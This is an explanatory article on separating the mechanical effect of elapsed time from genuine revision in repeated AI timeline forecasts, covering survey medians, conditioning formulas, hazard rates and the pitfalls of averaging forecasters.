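# Separating the effect of elapsed time from genuine revision in repeated AI timeline forecasts

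## What AI timeline forecasts are and why two of them are hard to compare

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, usually that of human workers or above. Survey teams, forecasting websites and individual researchers have published such forecasts for years, and several have returned to the same question more than once. The difference between an old date and a new one does not by itself show whether the forecasters have changed their minds. Time has passed between the two forecasts without the event happening, and this alone should move the date, even for a forecaster who has learned nothing else.

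The surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and others at the research group AI Impacts show the difficulty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that can do everything human workers do. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, a shift the paper describes as "only one year earlier" in six years. But in August 2022, just after the second survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) had described the same change as a timeline "about eight years shorter", down from 45 years to 37.

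Both descriptions are correct. One year of the difference between them comes from a correction. AI Impacts first calculated the 2022 date as 2059, then made small changes to the code and data cleaning that moved it to 2060. That correction is as large as the whole difference between 2061 and 2060, so the one-year difference can't support much of a conclusion. The rest comes from counting in two different ways. Neither count shows whether researchers in 2022 held much the same view as researchers in 2016, or had come to expect the machines sooner but the six years between the surveys hid the change.

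### The distribution behind a date

A forecaster who thinks carefully about when an event will happen has an arrival distribution, which gives a probability for every possible date and for the event never happening. A single year such as 2061 summarizes that distribution. The distribution is usually drawn as a cumulative curve, with calendar years along the bottom and, above each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve can only rise or stay level. If the forecaster gives "never" a 10% chance, it flattens out at 90%. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, plots such curves for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, along with those of randomly selected respondents, which differ enormously from one another.

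The median date is where the curve crosses 50%, meaning the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the event will have happened by then. The 10% date is where it crosses 10%. Two forecasters can give the same median date but very different 10% dates, and that difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about being caught unprepared.

The forecasting website Metaculus shows a probability distribution for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). In one snapshot, the community of 1,499 forecasters gave a 25% chance by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038, with 1.7% left for dates after 2199. The second quarter of the probability spans three and a half years, while the third spans eight. Such lopsided distributions are common in AI forecasts because there is a limit to how soon the event can happen, but it may happen very late.

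People who speak of "a two-year timeline" seldom say which summary statistic they mean. The short note *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* argues that most of them probably mean the median. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with human-level ability across most kinds of work, though definitions vary.) The average date would be a poor choice because any chance that AGI never arrives makes the average infinite or undefined. A forecaster can average over only the cases where AGI does arrive, but that figure leaves out the chance of "never". The median is still a finite date as long as "never" gets less than half the probability.

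A third summary is the mode, the single most likely year, and mixing it up with the median has already produced bad news stories. The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. When it published new forecasts some months later, several newspapers reported that it had pushed its dates back. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complains that the *Washington Post*, among its other comparisons, had set the old mode against a new median. In a lopsided distribution the most likely year usually comes well before the median, so a comparison like that finds a delay even if the forecaster has not moved at all. (The group had in fact moved somewhat later, which made the mistake harder to spot.)

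### What the researchers were forecasting

The event being forecast also needs a fixed definition. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey team told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. HLMI could therefore arrive while most people still had their jobs. The team also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their forecasts apply only to a world without a great war or collapse.

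The same surveys also ask about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when this is true of every occupation. As in the first question, the machines only have to be possible to build. Respondents put FAOL decades later than the first event, even though the two look almost the same, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The FAOL question does not tell respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted, and it follows a series of questions about particular jobs. Either difference might affect the answers.

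Forecasts from different years are best compared on the same question. The gap between an HLMI date from one year and an FAOL date from another reflects the change of question far more than any change of view. Comparing forecasts of "AGI" can lead to the same error on a larger scale, because definitions of the term differ. The Metaculus question includes robotic abilities in its definition, while the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a large expert panel, has used one that covers only non-physical work.

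### Dates and years remaining

Even when the question stays the same, the answer can be reported as a date or as the number of years until that date. The table below gives the HLMI medians from the three surveys in both forms.

| Survey | Median date for HLMI | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The last column shows the forecast date getting seven years closer and then fourteen years closer. Elapsed time accounts for six of the seven years, because any fixed date gets six years closer in six years, and for one of the fourteen. Someone who reads only that column would see a steady approach, while someone who reads only the dates would see six years of standstill and then a jump.

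The date and distance columns set different standards for "no change". A forecaster who answered 2061 in 2016 and has not changed their mind should still answer 2061 in 2022 by the first standard, but should answer "45 years", meaning 2067, by the second. There is no general reason to accept either standard. What an unchanged forecaster should answer depends on the probabilities in their first forecast, particularly how much probability they placed on the years that have since passed.

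### What waiting does to an unchanged forecast

On 1 January 2030, a forecaster might be certain that some event will happen within ten years and give each year from 2030 to 2039 a 10% chance. The median date is then the end of 2034, five years away.

Two years pass without the event, which rules out the 20% chance that the forecaster gave to 2030 and 2031. Scaling the remaining 80% up to 100% gives each of the eight years from 2032 to 2039 a 12.5% chance. Four of those years make 50%, so the median date is now the end of 2035. It is one year later than before, and the years remaining have dropped from five to four, although the forecaster has not changed their mind about anything. The 10% date moves further, from the end of 2030 to October 2032.

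Non-arrival means that the event has not happened by the time of the second forecast. The conditioned old forecast is the earlier distribution with the elapsed period removed and the rest rescaled. The elapsed-time shift is how far the median date moves from the original forecast to the conditioned one, which in this example is one year later. The genuine revision is the difference between the conditioned old forecast and the new forecast. The total change between the two published median dates is the elapsed-time shift plus the genuine revision.

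Suppose the forecaster now publishes a new median in January 2032. The table gives four possibilities.

| New median date | Change in the date | Years remaining (five in 2030) | Genuine revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2033 | 1 year earlier | 2 | 2 years earlier |
| End of 2034 | none | 3 | 1 year earlier |
| End of 2035 | 1 year later | 4 | none |
| End of 2036 | 2 years later | 5 | 1 year later |

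A forecaster who repeats the old date has revised toward an earlier arrival, and one who keeps saying "five years away" has revised toward a later one. The forecaster who pushes the date back by a year has not changed their view, though a newspaper might describe them as backing down. The sizes of these effects depend on this particular distribution, but under any distribution non-arrival can only push the median date later or leave it unchanged, because it rules out the earliest dates.

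Two years without the event may also suggest that the problem is harder than it looked, but a consistent forecaster's old forecast, once conditioned on those years, already accounts for this. A forecaster who thought in 2030 that the event would come either quickly or only after a long struggle would have put a lot of probability on the first years and spread the rest over a long tail. Removing the first years would leave the tail. Some forecasting methods build in this lesson explicitly. In the method from Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors*, for example, each year of research without AGI counts as evidence about the chance of success in the next.

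The 2016 forecast had a median of 2061 and gave some probability to arrival by 2022. When those years passed without arrival, that alone should have pushed the median past 2061. The 2022 median was 2060, which points to some genuine revision towards earlier dates, though the size of that revision depends on the rest of the 2016 curve. Between 2022 and 2023 the median date moved thirteen years earlier. Non-arrival can't explain any of that shift, because it only pushes the median later.

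"Genuine revision" is a generous name because it covers every source of change between forecasts except the fact that AI has not yet arrived. It includes new evidence about AI, but also rewording, changes in the statistics and a different set of people answering.

### Who repeats their forecasts

The AI Impacts surveys are repeated cross-sections, meaning the survey team asks a new sample of researchers in each round. The headline dates come from an aggregate forecast, a single distribution that the team makes by averaging the respondents' individual curves. This distribution is not any particular respondent's forecast, and most of the researchers who contributed to the 2022 figure did not contribute to the 2016 one.

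In a panel, the same people answer again, so a change in the answers can't come from a change in the sample. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues went back in 2019 to respondents from the 2016 survey and could match 49 of them across the three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a much larger panel of 264 matched experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events), but both times they predicted how much AI will have affected society by 2040, not when something will arrive.

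On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time, and the site combines the entries into a running community forecast. Two of its questions have been open since 2020, one about a "weakly general" AI system and a more demanding one about a "general" system. They provide a nearly continuous record of forecasts from a changing group of people.

Finally, a few individuals publish their own median dates and explain each change, so readers can compare the same person's old and new views and see the stated reason for the difference. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their dates for highly automated AI research sharply earlier, less than three months after their previous forecast. They said the biggest single reason was a report by the evaluation group METR on how fast AI progress has become.

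### Reading "experts now expect AI sooner"

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, reports that every group it covers had shortened its estimates in recent years. Its lead chart shows the Metaculus estimate for AGI falling from 50 years away to five over four years. Elapsed time accounts for four of those 45 years, so the forecast date moved about 41 years earlier. Four years without AGI would by themselves push the date later, so the genuine revision must be at least that large, and the chart gives the right impression. A smaller drop might be misleading. If a group's timeline shrinks from 20 years to 17 over four years, its forecast date has moved a year later. Because the passing of four years without AI also pushes the date later, the group could have revised its view toward an earlier arrival, toward a later one, or not at all.

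The headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a November 2026 article in the magazine *Defense One*, is harder to check. It reports that experts say superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, "may arrive as soon as next year". That phrase describes the early end of a distribution of possible arrival dates. An expert whose median date is many years off could hold that view, and could have held it a year ago too. The words "I was seriously wrong" suggest a real change of mind, but measuring it would require the same person's earlier probabilities for the same event.

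A reader deciding how quickly to prepare needs only the current distribution and the years remaining. Someone using shifts in expert opinion to judge whether recent AI progress has been faster than experts expected needs the genuine revision. The raw change in date is a biased measure of that revision if the old forecast gave substantial probability to the years that have since passed, because it makes shortenings look smaller than they were and lengthenings look larger.

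## Calculating the shift that elapsed time alone produces

To correct a raw change in date, a reader needs to know how far the elapsed years would have moved the old forecast by themselves. Anyone who has the forecaster's earlier distribution can work this out exactly. The simplest case has one forecaster answering the same question twice, in the same words. (Averaging many people's forecasts brings complications of its own.)

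### Conditioning the old forecast

Count time in years from the first forecast, and let T be the moment the event happens. F(t) is the old probability that it happens by year t, which is the height of the cumulative curve, and S(t) = 1 − F(t) is the old probability that it does not. After s years without the event, the conditioned old forecast is

F(t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)), for every t after s

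The numerator is the old probability of arrival between year s and year t. The denominator is the old probability that the event would not have happened by year s, including the chance that it never happens.

Engineers and medical statisticians faced this problem long before AI forecasters did, because they want to know how much longer a machine part or a patient will last after surviving so far. For an AI forecast, "survival" means that the event has not happened yet. *Percentile Residual Life Functions* (Joe and Proschan, 1984) defines the percentiles of the remaining life, and *Percentile Residual Life Orders* (Franco-Pereira, Lillo and colleagues, 2008) gives a formula that works directly on a published curve. The conditioned date for a probability α is the date at which the old curve reaches α + (1 − α)F(s), where F(s) is the probability the old curve gave to the event happening by the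 current date, s.

The conditioned median is the date at which the old forecast's cumulative probability reaches (1 + F(s))/2, where F(s) is the probability the forecaster had put on the years that have passed. If that was 10%, the conditioned median is the old 55% date, and the conditioned 10% date is the old 19% date. Anyone can read these dates off a printed curve with a ruler, without fitting an equation.

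If a forecast gives "never" a large probability, elapsed time alone can leave it without a median date. Suppose a forecaster initially gives "never" 40%, so the forecast has a median date. If the years that held 20% of the probability pass without the event, "never" rises to half of the remaining probability. After any further wait, it exceeds half and the forecast no longer has a median date.

### How fast the median recedes

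The hazard h(t) is the chance per year that the event happens at year t, given that it has not happened before then. It equals f(t)/S(t), where f(t) is the slope of F at year t.

The conditioned median m is the year at which S(m) = S(s)/2. As s advances, the right-hand side falls at a rate of f(s)/2 per year. The left-hand side has to keep up, and it falls by f(m) for each year that m moves later. So the median recedes at f(s) / 2f(m) years per year. Because S(s) is exactly twice S(m), this simplifies to

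rate at which the median recedes = h(now) / h(median date)

The current hazard determines how much probability each year of waiting removes. The hazard at the median date determines how far the median must move to compensate. When that hazard is high, the median moves less, because a short step covers a lot of probability. The same cancellation works for any other percentile, with the hazard at that percentile's date in the denominator. *The Decreasing Percentile Residual Life Aging Notion* (Franco-Pereira, Lillo and Shaked, 2010) differentiates the residual life in the same way, and credits the resulting comparison of hazards to Joe and Proschan and to an earlier paper by Haines and Singpurwalla.

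We can check this with the forecaster who spread the event evenly over ten years. The hazard is 10% a year at the start and 20% at the median date, so the median recedes by half a year per year. At the 10% date the hazard is about 11%, so that date recedes by 0.9 years per year. Over two years, the median therefore moves later by one year and the 10% date by 1.8 years, as before.

Elapsed time alone does not shift a forecast if the forecaster had already ruled out AGI arriving in the years that passed. Someone who was sure in 2020 that AGI would not arrive before 2030 had a hazard of zero for the whole decade, so their median should not have moved.

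### Three forecasts with the same median

The size of the shift depends heavily on the shape of the curve. For example, three forecasters might each put the median 20 years away, and five years might then pass without the event.

The first forecaster thinks the hazard is constant, at about 3.5% a year. A commenter on *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* compares this to rolling a die until a 1 comes up, with a one in 20 chance on each roll. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, however many have already failed. The commenter finds this unchanging estimate predictable and sees nothing wrong with it. Similarly, a forecaster with a constant hazard will say "20 years away" every year without changing their mind.

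The second forecaster thinks the hazard starts at zero and rises linearly, perhaps because the field is still building what it needs. This gives a Weibull distribution with shape 2, where S(t) = (1/2)^((t/20)²) and the conditioned median is √(400 + s²).

The third forecaster has S(t) = 20/(20 + t), so the hazard falls from 5% a year at the start to 2.5% a year by year 20.

| Hazard | Chance given to the first five years | Median date | 10% date |
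|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 16% | year 20 to year 25 | year 3.0 to year 8.0 |
| Rising | 4% | year 20 to year 20.6 | year 7.8 to year 9.3 |
| Falling | 20% | year 20 to year 30 | year 2.2 to year 7.8 |

If the forecasters learn nothing over five years except that the event has not happened, the median time remaining is then 20 years for the first, 15.6 for the second and 25 for the third. If all three instead repeat their original median date, they have revised towards earlier arrival by 5, 0.6 and 10 years respectively. A reader who has only the original and repeated medians cannot distinguish these cases.

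In the third curve, the median remaining time grows as the forecaster waits, because they are unsure what the hazard is. Suppose they believe that the hazard is constant but might be high or low, and their belief over its possible values follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5% a year. Averaging over those values gives exactly 20/(20 + t). Each year without the event counts against the high values, so the low ones gain weight. Schmittlein and Morrison (1981), in *The Median Residual Lifetime*, studied the wider family of such mixtures, which are a form of Pareto distribution, and showed that their median remaining life grows linearly. They call the Pareto the only distribution with this property. That must depend on some further condition, because Lillo (2005), in *On the median residual lifetime and its aging properties*, points out that the median remaining life does not determine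 a distribution by itself. So even a perfect record of how one forecaster's median would respond to waiting might not determine the rest of the curve.

### A published forecast that learns from failure

Davidson (2021) based the AI forecast in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, almost entirely on this kind of reasoning. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had heard only how much effort was going into the field and that AGI had not arrived. The Epoch AI explainer mentioned earlier uses this method.

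Davidson treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. After n failed years, the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance of success that the forecaster gave to the first year, and v, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, sets how firmly they hold that opinion. When v is high, failures hardly change their estimate. Laplace's rule of succession is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson rejects it for AGI because it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten.

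With v = 1, the median is N − 1 years away, and n failed years change N to N + n. Each failed year therefore adds one year to the median remaining time and moves the median date two years later. With N = 21, this matches the third curve in the table in every year.

A little evidence can move a median by many years when the median lies far out in a long tail. For example, Davidson's central value for N is 300 when trials are calendar years, which put the median 299 years away in 1956. After 64 failed years it was 363 years away, so the date had moved 128 years later, even though the chance for the coming year had only fallen from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364.

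The choice of v matters as much as the choice of curve did above. The middle column below gives Davidson's figures for a forecaster who starts at 1 in 100. The last column comes from the rate formula, which gives approximately 2^(1/v) for this model.

| Virtual successes (v) | Chance for the next year after 50 failures | Years the median recedes per failed year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 105 | 1.07 |
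| 2 | 1 in 125 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 in 150 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 600 | about 1,000 |

Davidson finds the update in the first row too small and the one in the last row much too large, and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. Even within that range, the median recedes by anything from two to four years per year. (Davidson says in passing that with v = 0.5, something that has gone on for Y years should go on for about another 2Y. That figure is one divided by the chance for the next year. The median is 3Y.)

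The report's headline estimate combines several versions of the rule, some of which count researchers or computing power instead of years. It gave AGI an 8.0% chance by the end of 2036. Davidson also worked out what that would become on the assumption of no AGI by 2025, for readers in 2021 who felt able to rule out the next few years, and got 4.6%. Those years have since passed, and the same calculation is now an ordinary case of conditioning. The whole drop comes from elapsed time. Working backwards through the formula, the model must have put about 3.6% on 2021 to 2025, nearly half of its total up to 2036. (Both figures are far below what most forecasters say now, partly because the method deliberately ignores everything AI systems can do.)

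A forecaster who combines several models also has to update the weights on those models, as well as the forecast within each one. Davidson illustrates this with a button. A coin toss has decided whether each press has an 80% or a 1% chance of making a popping sound, so the chance of a pop on the first press is 40.5%. If the first press is silent, the button is more likely to be the 1% kind, and the chance of a pop on the second press should fall to about 14%. Someone who updated within each model but left the weights at fifty-fifty would still say 40.5%. With AI forecasts, the same mistake leaves too much weight on the models that gave AGI a high probability of arriving by now, which makes the elapsed-time shift too small.

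### Two bounds that need no curve

Most forecasters never publish a full distribution, so it helps to know what two dates can show without one.

The conditioning formula implies that non-arrival alone never moves a date earlier. The conditioned probability of arrival by year t is at most F(t), because this inequality simplifies to F(t)F(s) ≤ F(s), which holds since no probability exceeds one. The conditioned curve therefore lies on or below the old one at every date and reaches 10%, 50% or any other level no sooner. This holds for a curve of any shape, whatever the forecaster's reasoning.

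If the hazard does not fall over time, non-arrival moves a date later by at most the time that has passed. The hazard from year s onward is at least as high, year for year, as it was from the start, so the event is at least as likely to happen within any given number of years from then as it was within the same number of years from the start. The time remaining therefore can't have grown. In the table, the constant hazard moves the date by exactly this limit, five years in five years, while the falling hazard moves it by more than that.

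The first bound means that the genuine revision is at least as large as any visible shortening. The second bound adds a test for delays. If the new median is later by more than the time elapsed, the forecaster has revised towards later arrival, as long as their hazard was not falling. Smaller delays are ambiguous, and many published AI forecasts show delays of this size.

The condition on the hazard can fail even for an ordinary distribution, since many people's distributions rise to a peak and then trail off. Toby Ord's *Broad timelines* gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, who puts 28% on transformative AI arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. If it has not arrived before a given term, the chance of it arriving during that term is 28%, 49% and 35% respectively. The median starts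 in the second term, where the hazard is highest, so it recedes slowly at first. If the current term ends without transformative AI, however, the median will be just inside the third term, where the hazard is lower than in the second. Each further year of waiting would then push the median back by about a year and a half, assuming an even hazard within each term, so the upper limit fails for this forecaster after a few years.

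Davidson found the same rise and fall in a variant of the model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. The annual chance of AGI starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines.

The limit can still hold when the hazard dips temporarily. For the median, the rate formula requires only that the hazard now is no higher than the hazard at the median date. Franco-Pereira and colleagues (2010) construct a hazard that falls to zero before rising again, and it can be set up so that the median remaining time never grows. In their example, however, the date for some earlier percentile recedes faster than time passes. Checking the condition for the median therefore doesn't show that it holds for the 10% date.

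### Splitting the change in the whole curve

Comparing median dates can miss a revision, because a forecaster might keep the same median while moving a lot of probability from the middle of the curve to the far tail. A measure from information theory covers the whole distribution and exactly separates the effect of elapsed time from that of genuine revision.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(new, old), measures how far a new distribution has moved from an old one. It is the average of log(new/old) over the dates, weighted by the new probabilities, and it is zero only if the two are identical. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Learning that an event with a 50% chance has happened moves a distribution by one bit. For any new forecast that gives no probability to the years already past,

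KL(new, old) = KL(new, conditioned old) + log(1/S(s))

On every date after s, the old probability equals the conditioned old probability multiplied by S(s). So log(new/old) equals log(new/conditioned old) plus the constant log(1/S(s)), and the averages of the two logs differ by that same constant.

The last term is the shift due to elapsed time, which the forecaster cannot control. Any forecast that accepts the event has not happened yet must differ from the old one by at least that much, and conditioning the old forecast on that fact changes it by exactly this minimum. An appendix to *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper about storing scanned text in databases, proves this minimum. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) starts instead from a maximum-entropy principle and derives the ordinary conditioning formula.

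For the three forecasters above, five years without the event provide 0.25 bits of information with a constant hazard, 0.06 with a rising one and 0.32 with a falling one. The third forecaster's median moves twice as far as the first's, although the two receive similar amounts of information, since both had thought five years without the event about 80% likely. The extra five years of movement come from the thin tail of the third forecaster's distribution.

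The split measures the size of a revision but not its direction, and that size becomes infinite if the new forecast puts any probability where the old one had none. It also requires both full distributions, but most published forecasts include only dates.

### When expected signs of progress are missing

During a year without AGI, a forecaster usually also learns whether the developments they expected along the way, such as better systems or particular breakthroughs, have happened. If they haven't, the forecast should move later than the conditioning formula alone would move it. Someone could reasonably object that this extra shift is also an effect of time passing without progress, and so shouldn't be counted as "genuine revision".

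The effect can be very large. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to a fast path, where the event arrives between years 8 and 12, and 40% to a slow path, where it arrives between years 30 and 50, with the probability spread evenly within each range. The median is a little after year 11. Clear signs have a 90% chance of appearing by year 5 on the fast path, but only a 10% chance on the slow path.

At year 5 there are no signs. The probability of being on the fast path and seeing no signs was 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and for the slow path it was 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The probability of the fast path therefore falls to one in seven, and the median moves to year 38. The elapsed-time shift over those five years is zero, because the forecaster gave the event no chance of happening before year 8. The full 27-year change in the median is genuine revision, as is the corresponding 0.65 bits, which is twice the largest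 elapsed-time term in the three examples above.

For some events, nearly all the information arrives this way. Davidson gives the example of a large settlement on Mars, which would give clear warning years in advance, and suggests that for such events it makes more sense to forecast when the warning will come. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New Paper* describes how Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen tried this for AGI. They forecast when it will become clear how much further progress AGI needs, which they compare to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway. They also argue for a Pareto distribution over that waiting time, so their median date would move later by more than a year for each year that passes without that clarity.

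The objection is right about the size of the effect, but the old arrival distribution doesn't contain the information needed to calculate it. Another forecaster could publish exactly the same curve and expect no signs on either path until a few months before arrival. Five uneventful years should leave that person's forecast unchanged. Both forecasters have the same conditioned old forecast but differ in their beliefs about warning signs, which forecasters almost never write down as probabilities. If a forecaster did publish those probabilities, a reader could also condition on the missing signs and remove their effect. Otherwise, that effect stays in the remainder.

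A forecaster can therefore make a genuine revision while following the beliefs they started with. The forecaster with the two paths did so without admitting a mistake or receiving any dramatic news.

### Which changes a forecaster can see coming

Unlike genuine revision, the shift from elapsed time is predictable. A forecaster can calculate today where their median will be if five years pass without the event and they learn nothing else. It would be a mistake to move the median there now, because the event might happen within those five years, and that possibility offsets the shift to a later date.

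Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, describes this balance for questions about whether an event will happen by a certain date. With a constant hazard, the forecast probability falls slightly almost every day and occasionally jumps because the event has happened. Lewis says that a question asking for the date itself would not show this mechanical effect, but the three curves above suggest otherwise, since their medians drift later.

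Genuine revisions should average out to zero. For any future date, the forecaster has some probability that the event will have happened by then. Assuming the event does not happen in the next five years, their probability at the end of that time, averaged over everything they might learn, has to equal the conditioned old one. Otherwise they would already expect to be more or less confident later and should change their forecast now. In the two-path example, the chance of arrival by year 12 starts at 60%. There is a 58% chance that signs will appear by year 5 and raise it to 93%, and a 42% chance that they will not and it will fall to 14%. The weighted average is 60%.

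Lewis shows that a coherent forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of their next change of mind, although people often claim otherwise. Someone who in early 2022 gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election should have expected the next piece of news to favor him, because they thought he was more likely to win than lose. Suppose good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. For the average change to be zero, good news must be twice as likely as bad news, so the forecaster should expect to move up two times out of three.

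The averaging rule applies to probabilities, and medians need not follow it. In the two-path example, signs would bring the median forward from about year 11 to about year 10, and their absence would push it back to year 38. The forecaster should therefore put a 58% probability on their next revision being towards an earlier date. Yet the average of the two possible medians, weighted by their probabilities, is year 22, much later than the current median. Neither result is a sign of bad reasoning.

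A forecaster whose dates keep moving the same way, even after a correction for elapsed time, has not necessarily been slow to take in the evidence. Lewis's remedy is to check, across many resolved questions, whether events given 80% happen about 80% of the time. *Is Metaculus slow to update* ran a related test on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that a rise in the community forecast on one day made another rise less likely the next. For AGI there is only one event to forecast, and all the forecasters have watched the same few years of progress, so when many of them revise in the same direction at once, their revisions are much closer to one observation than to many.

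## What changes when the forecast comes from a group

Most well-known AI timelines are averages of many people's forecasts. There is only one way to condition a single forecaster's old forecast on non-arrival, but there are two ways to do it for a group, and the two can give answers decades apart. One is to condition each person's forecast and then average the results. The other is to average the forecasts and then condition the average.

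### Two people who never change their minds

Suppose two forecasters each believe that the hazard is constant. The early forecaster has a median of 5 years, or a hazard of about 14% a year. The late forecaster has a median of 100 years, or about 0.7% a year. Averaging their probabilities for each date, as AI Impacts does with its respondents, gives a median about 16 years away. The early forecaster puts the chance that the event will have happened by then at 89%, and the late forecaster puts it at 11%.

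Five years pass without the event. Because their hazards are constant, one person still answers "5 years" and the other "100 years". When a survey team asks them again, the median of their averaged distributions is still 16 years away, so the median date has moved five years later.

A reader who has only the original average curve might condition that instead. That curve gave a 27% probability to the first five years, so the new median is the old 63% date, year 45, which is 29 years later than the old median.

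| Forecast | Weight on the early forecaster | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Original average | 50% | year 16 |
| Condition each forecast, then average | 50% | year 21 |
| Average, then condition | 34% | year 45 |

The gap comes from the weights. If F_i and S_i are person i's own curves, conditioning the average gives

Σ S_i(s) F_i(t | T > s) / Σ S_i(s)

This is an average of the individually conditioned forecasts, but each person's weight is now the probability they gave to the event not happening by year s. That was 50% for the early forecaster and 97% for the late one. Weight moves to whoever gave the elapsed years the least probability. This is usually someone who expected a late date, but a person who gave 40% to the first five years and the rest to dates after year 60 would lose weight to someone who was certain of year 20.

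Demographers know this effect well. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, discuss released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending falls with time since release, perhaps only because the incorrigible ones soon drop out of the count. The average forecast behaves the same way. Its hazard falls from 7.3% a year at the start to 2.1% at the median date, although neither person's hazard changes. By the rate formula, its median therefore moves later by 3.5 years per year at first. In a survey, however, the early forecaster doesn't drop out and keeps full weight in the next round.

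### Why a different average does not solve the problem

Statisticians call a method of combining forecasts "externally Bayesian" if updating before or after combining gives the same result. The term comes from Madansky's 1964 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Externally Bayesian Groups*, which proposed that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) puts this in practical terms, as whether a panel should combine its opinions before or after it learns the outcome of an experiment.

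Ordinary averaging fails this test. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, only the logarithmic pool passes. This method raises each forecaster's probability density to the power of that forecaster's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out that if everyone rules out some possibilities and rescales, the relative probabilities of the remaining ones in the logarithmic pool do not change. This applies when forecasters rule out the years that have passed. For the two forecasters above, the pool has a constant hazard midway between theirs and a median of 9.5 years. After five years without the event, the median date moves exactly five years later, whether the forecasts are pooled before or after they are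 updated.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a different inconsistency in the logarithmic pool. For mutually exclusive outcomes A and B, the pooled probability of "A or B" need not equal the pooled probability of A plus that of B. Pooling the two forecasters' full distributions gives a 52% chance of arrival within ten years, but pooling only their probabilities of arrival within ten years gives 32%. The paper reports that no formula avoids both problems, although adopting one member's forecast does. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, proves that this "dictatorship" is the only method for which the order never matters, among methods that respect unanimous opinions and respond in the expected direction when everyone's opinion moves the same way.

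A popular alternative takes the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds at each date. For the two forecasters, this moves the median five years later in one order and three years later in the other. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that the method also fails on the AI Impacts data. At almost any date, many respondents' fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and these force the pooled value to 0% or 100% too.

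Taking the median respondent's probability at each date does better in one special case, when each person's hazard always keeps its rank within the group, because the same person is then in the middle before and after conditioning. For example, adding a third forecaster with a constant hazard and a median of 20 years gives a group median of year 20, which becomes year 25 whether we condition before or after taking the group median. If hazards change rank, the order can matter.

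### Which baseline to subtract

A repeated survey averages people's current forecasts. The right test of whether respondents have changed their minds is therefore to condition each old forecast, average the results and compare that average with the new one. Conditioning the old average instead would produce a large false revision. If the two forecasters kept their views, the new survey median would be year 21, but the baseline would be year 45, so they would seem to have moved 24 years towards earlier arrival.

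Conditioning the average instead shows what someone should now believe if they adopted the old average as their own forecast and have since learned only that the event has not happened. It makes sense for that person to give less weight to forecasters who thought it would probably have happened already.

Yang defends this shift in weight with an example about a disease outbreak. Alice gives 90% to no outbreak and 10% to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these updated views and trusts both people equally would give each possibility 50%. Someone who had averaged their original views would now give "mild" only 9%, because Alice had thought any outbreak unlikely. Yang concludes that averaging before updating need not give the same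 result as averaging afterward, since the updated forecasts leave out evidence about who predicted well. There is no such evidence when everyone gave the observed event the same probability, so for AI timelines, the two baselines coincide if all the forecasters gave the elapsed years the same total probability.

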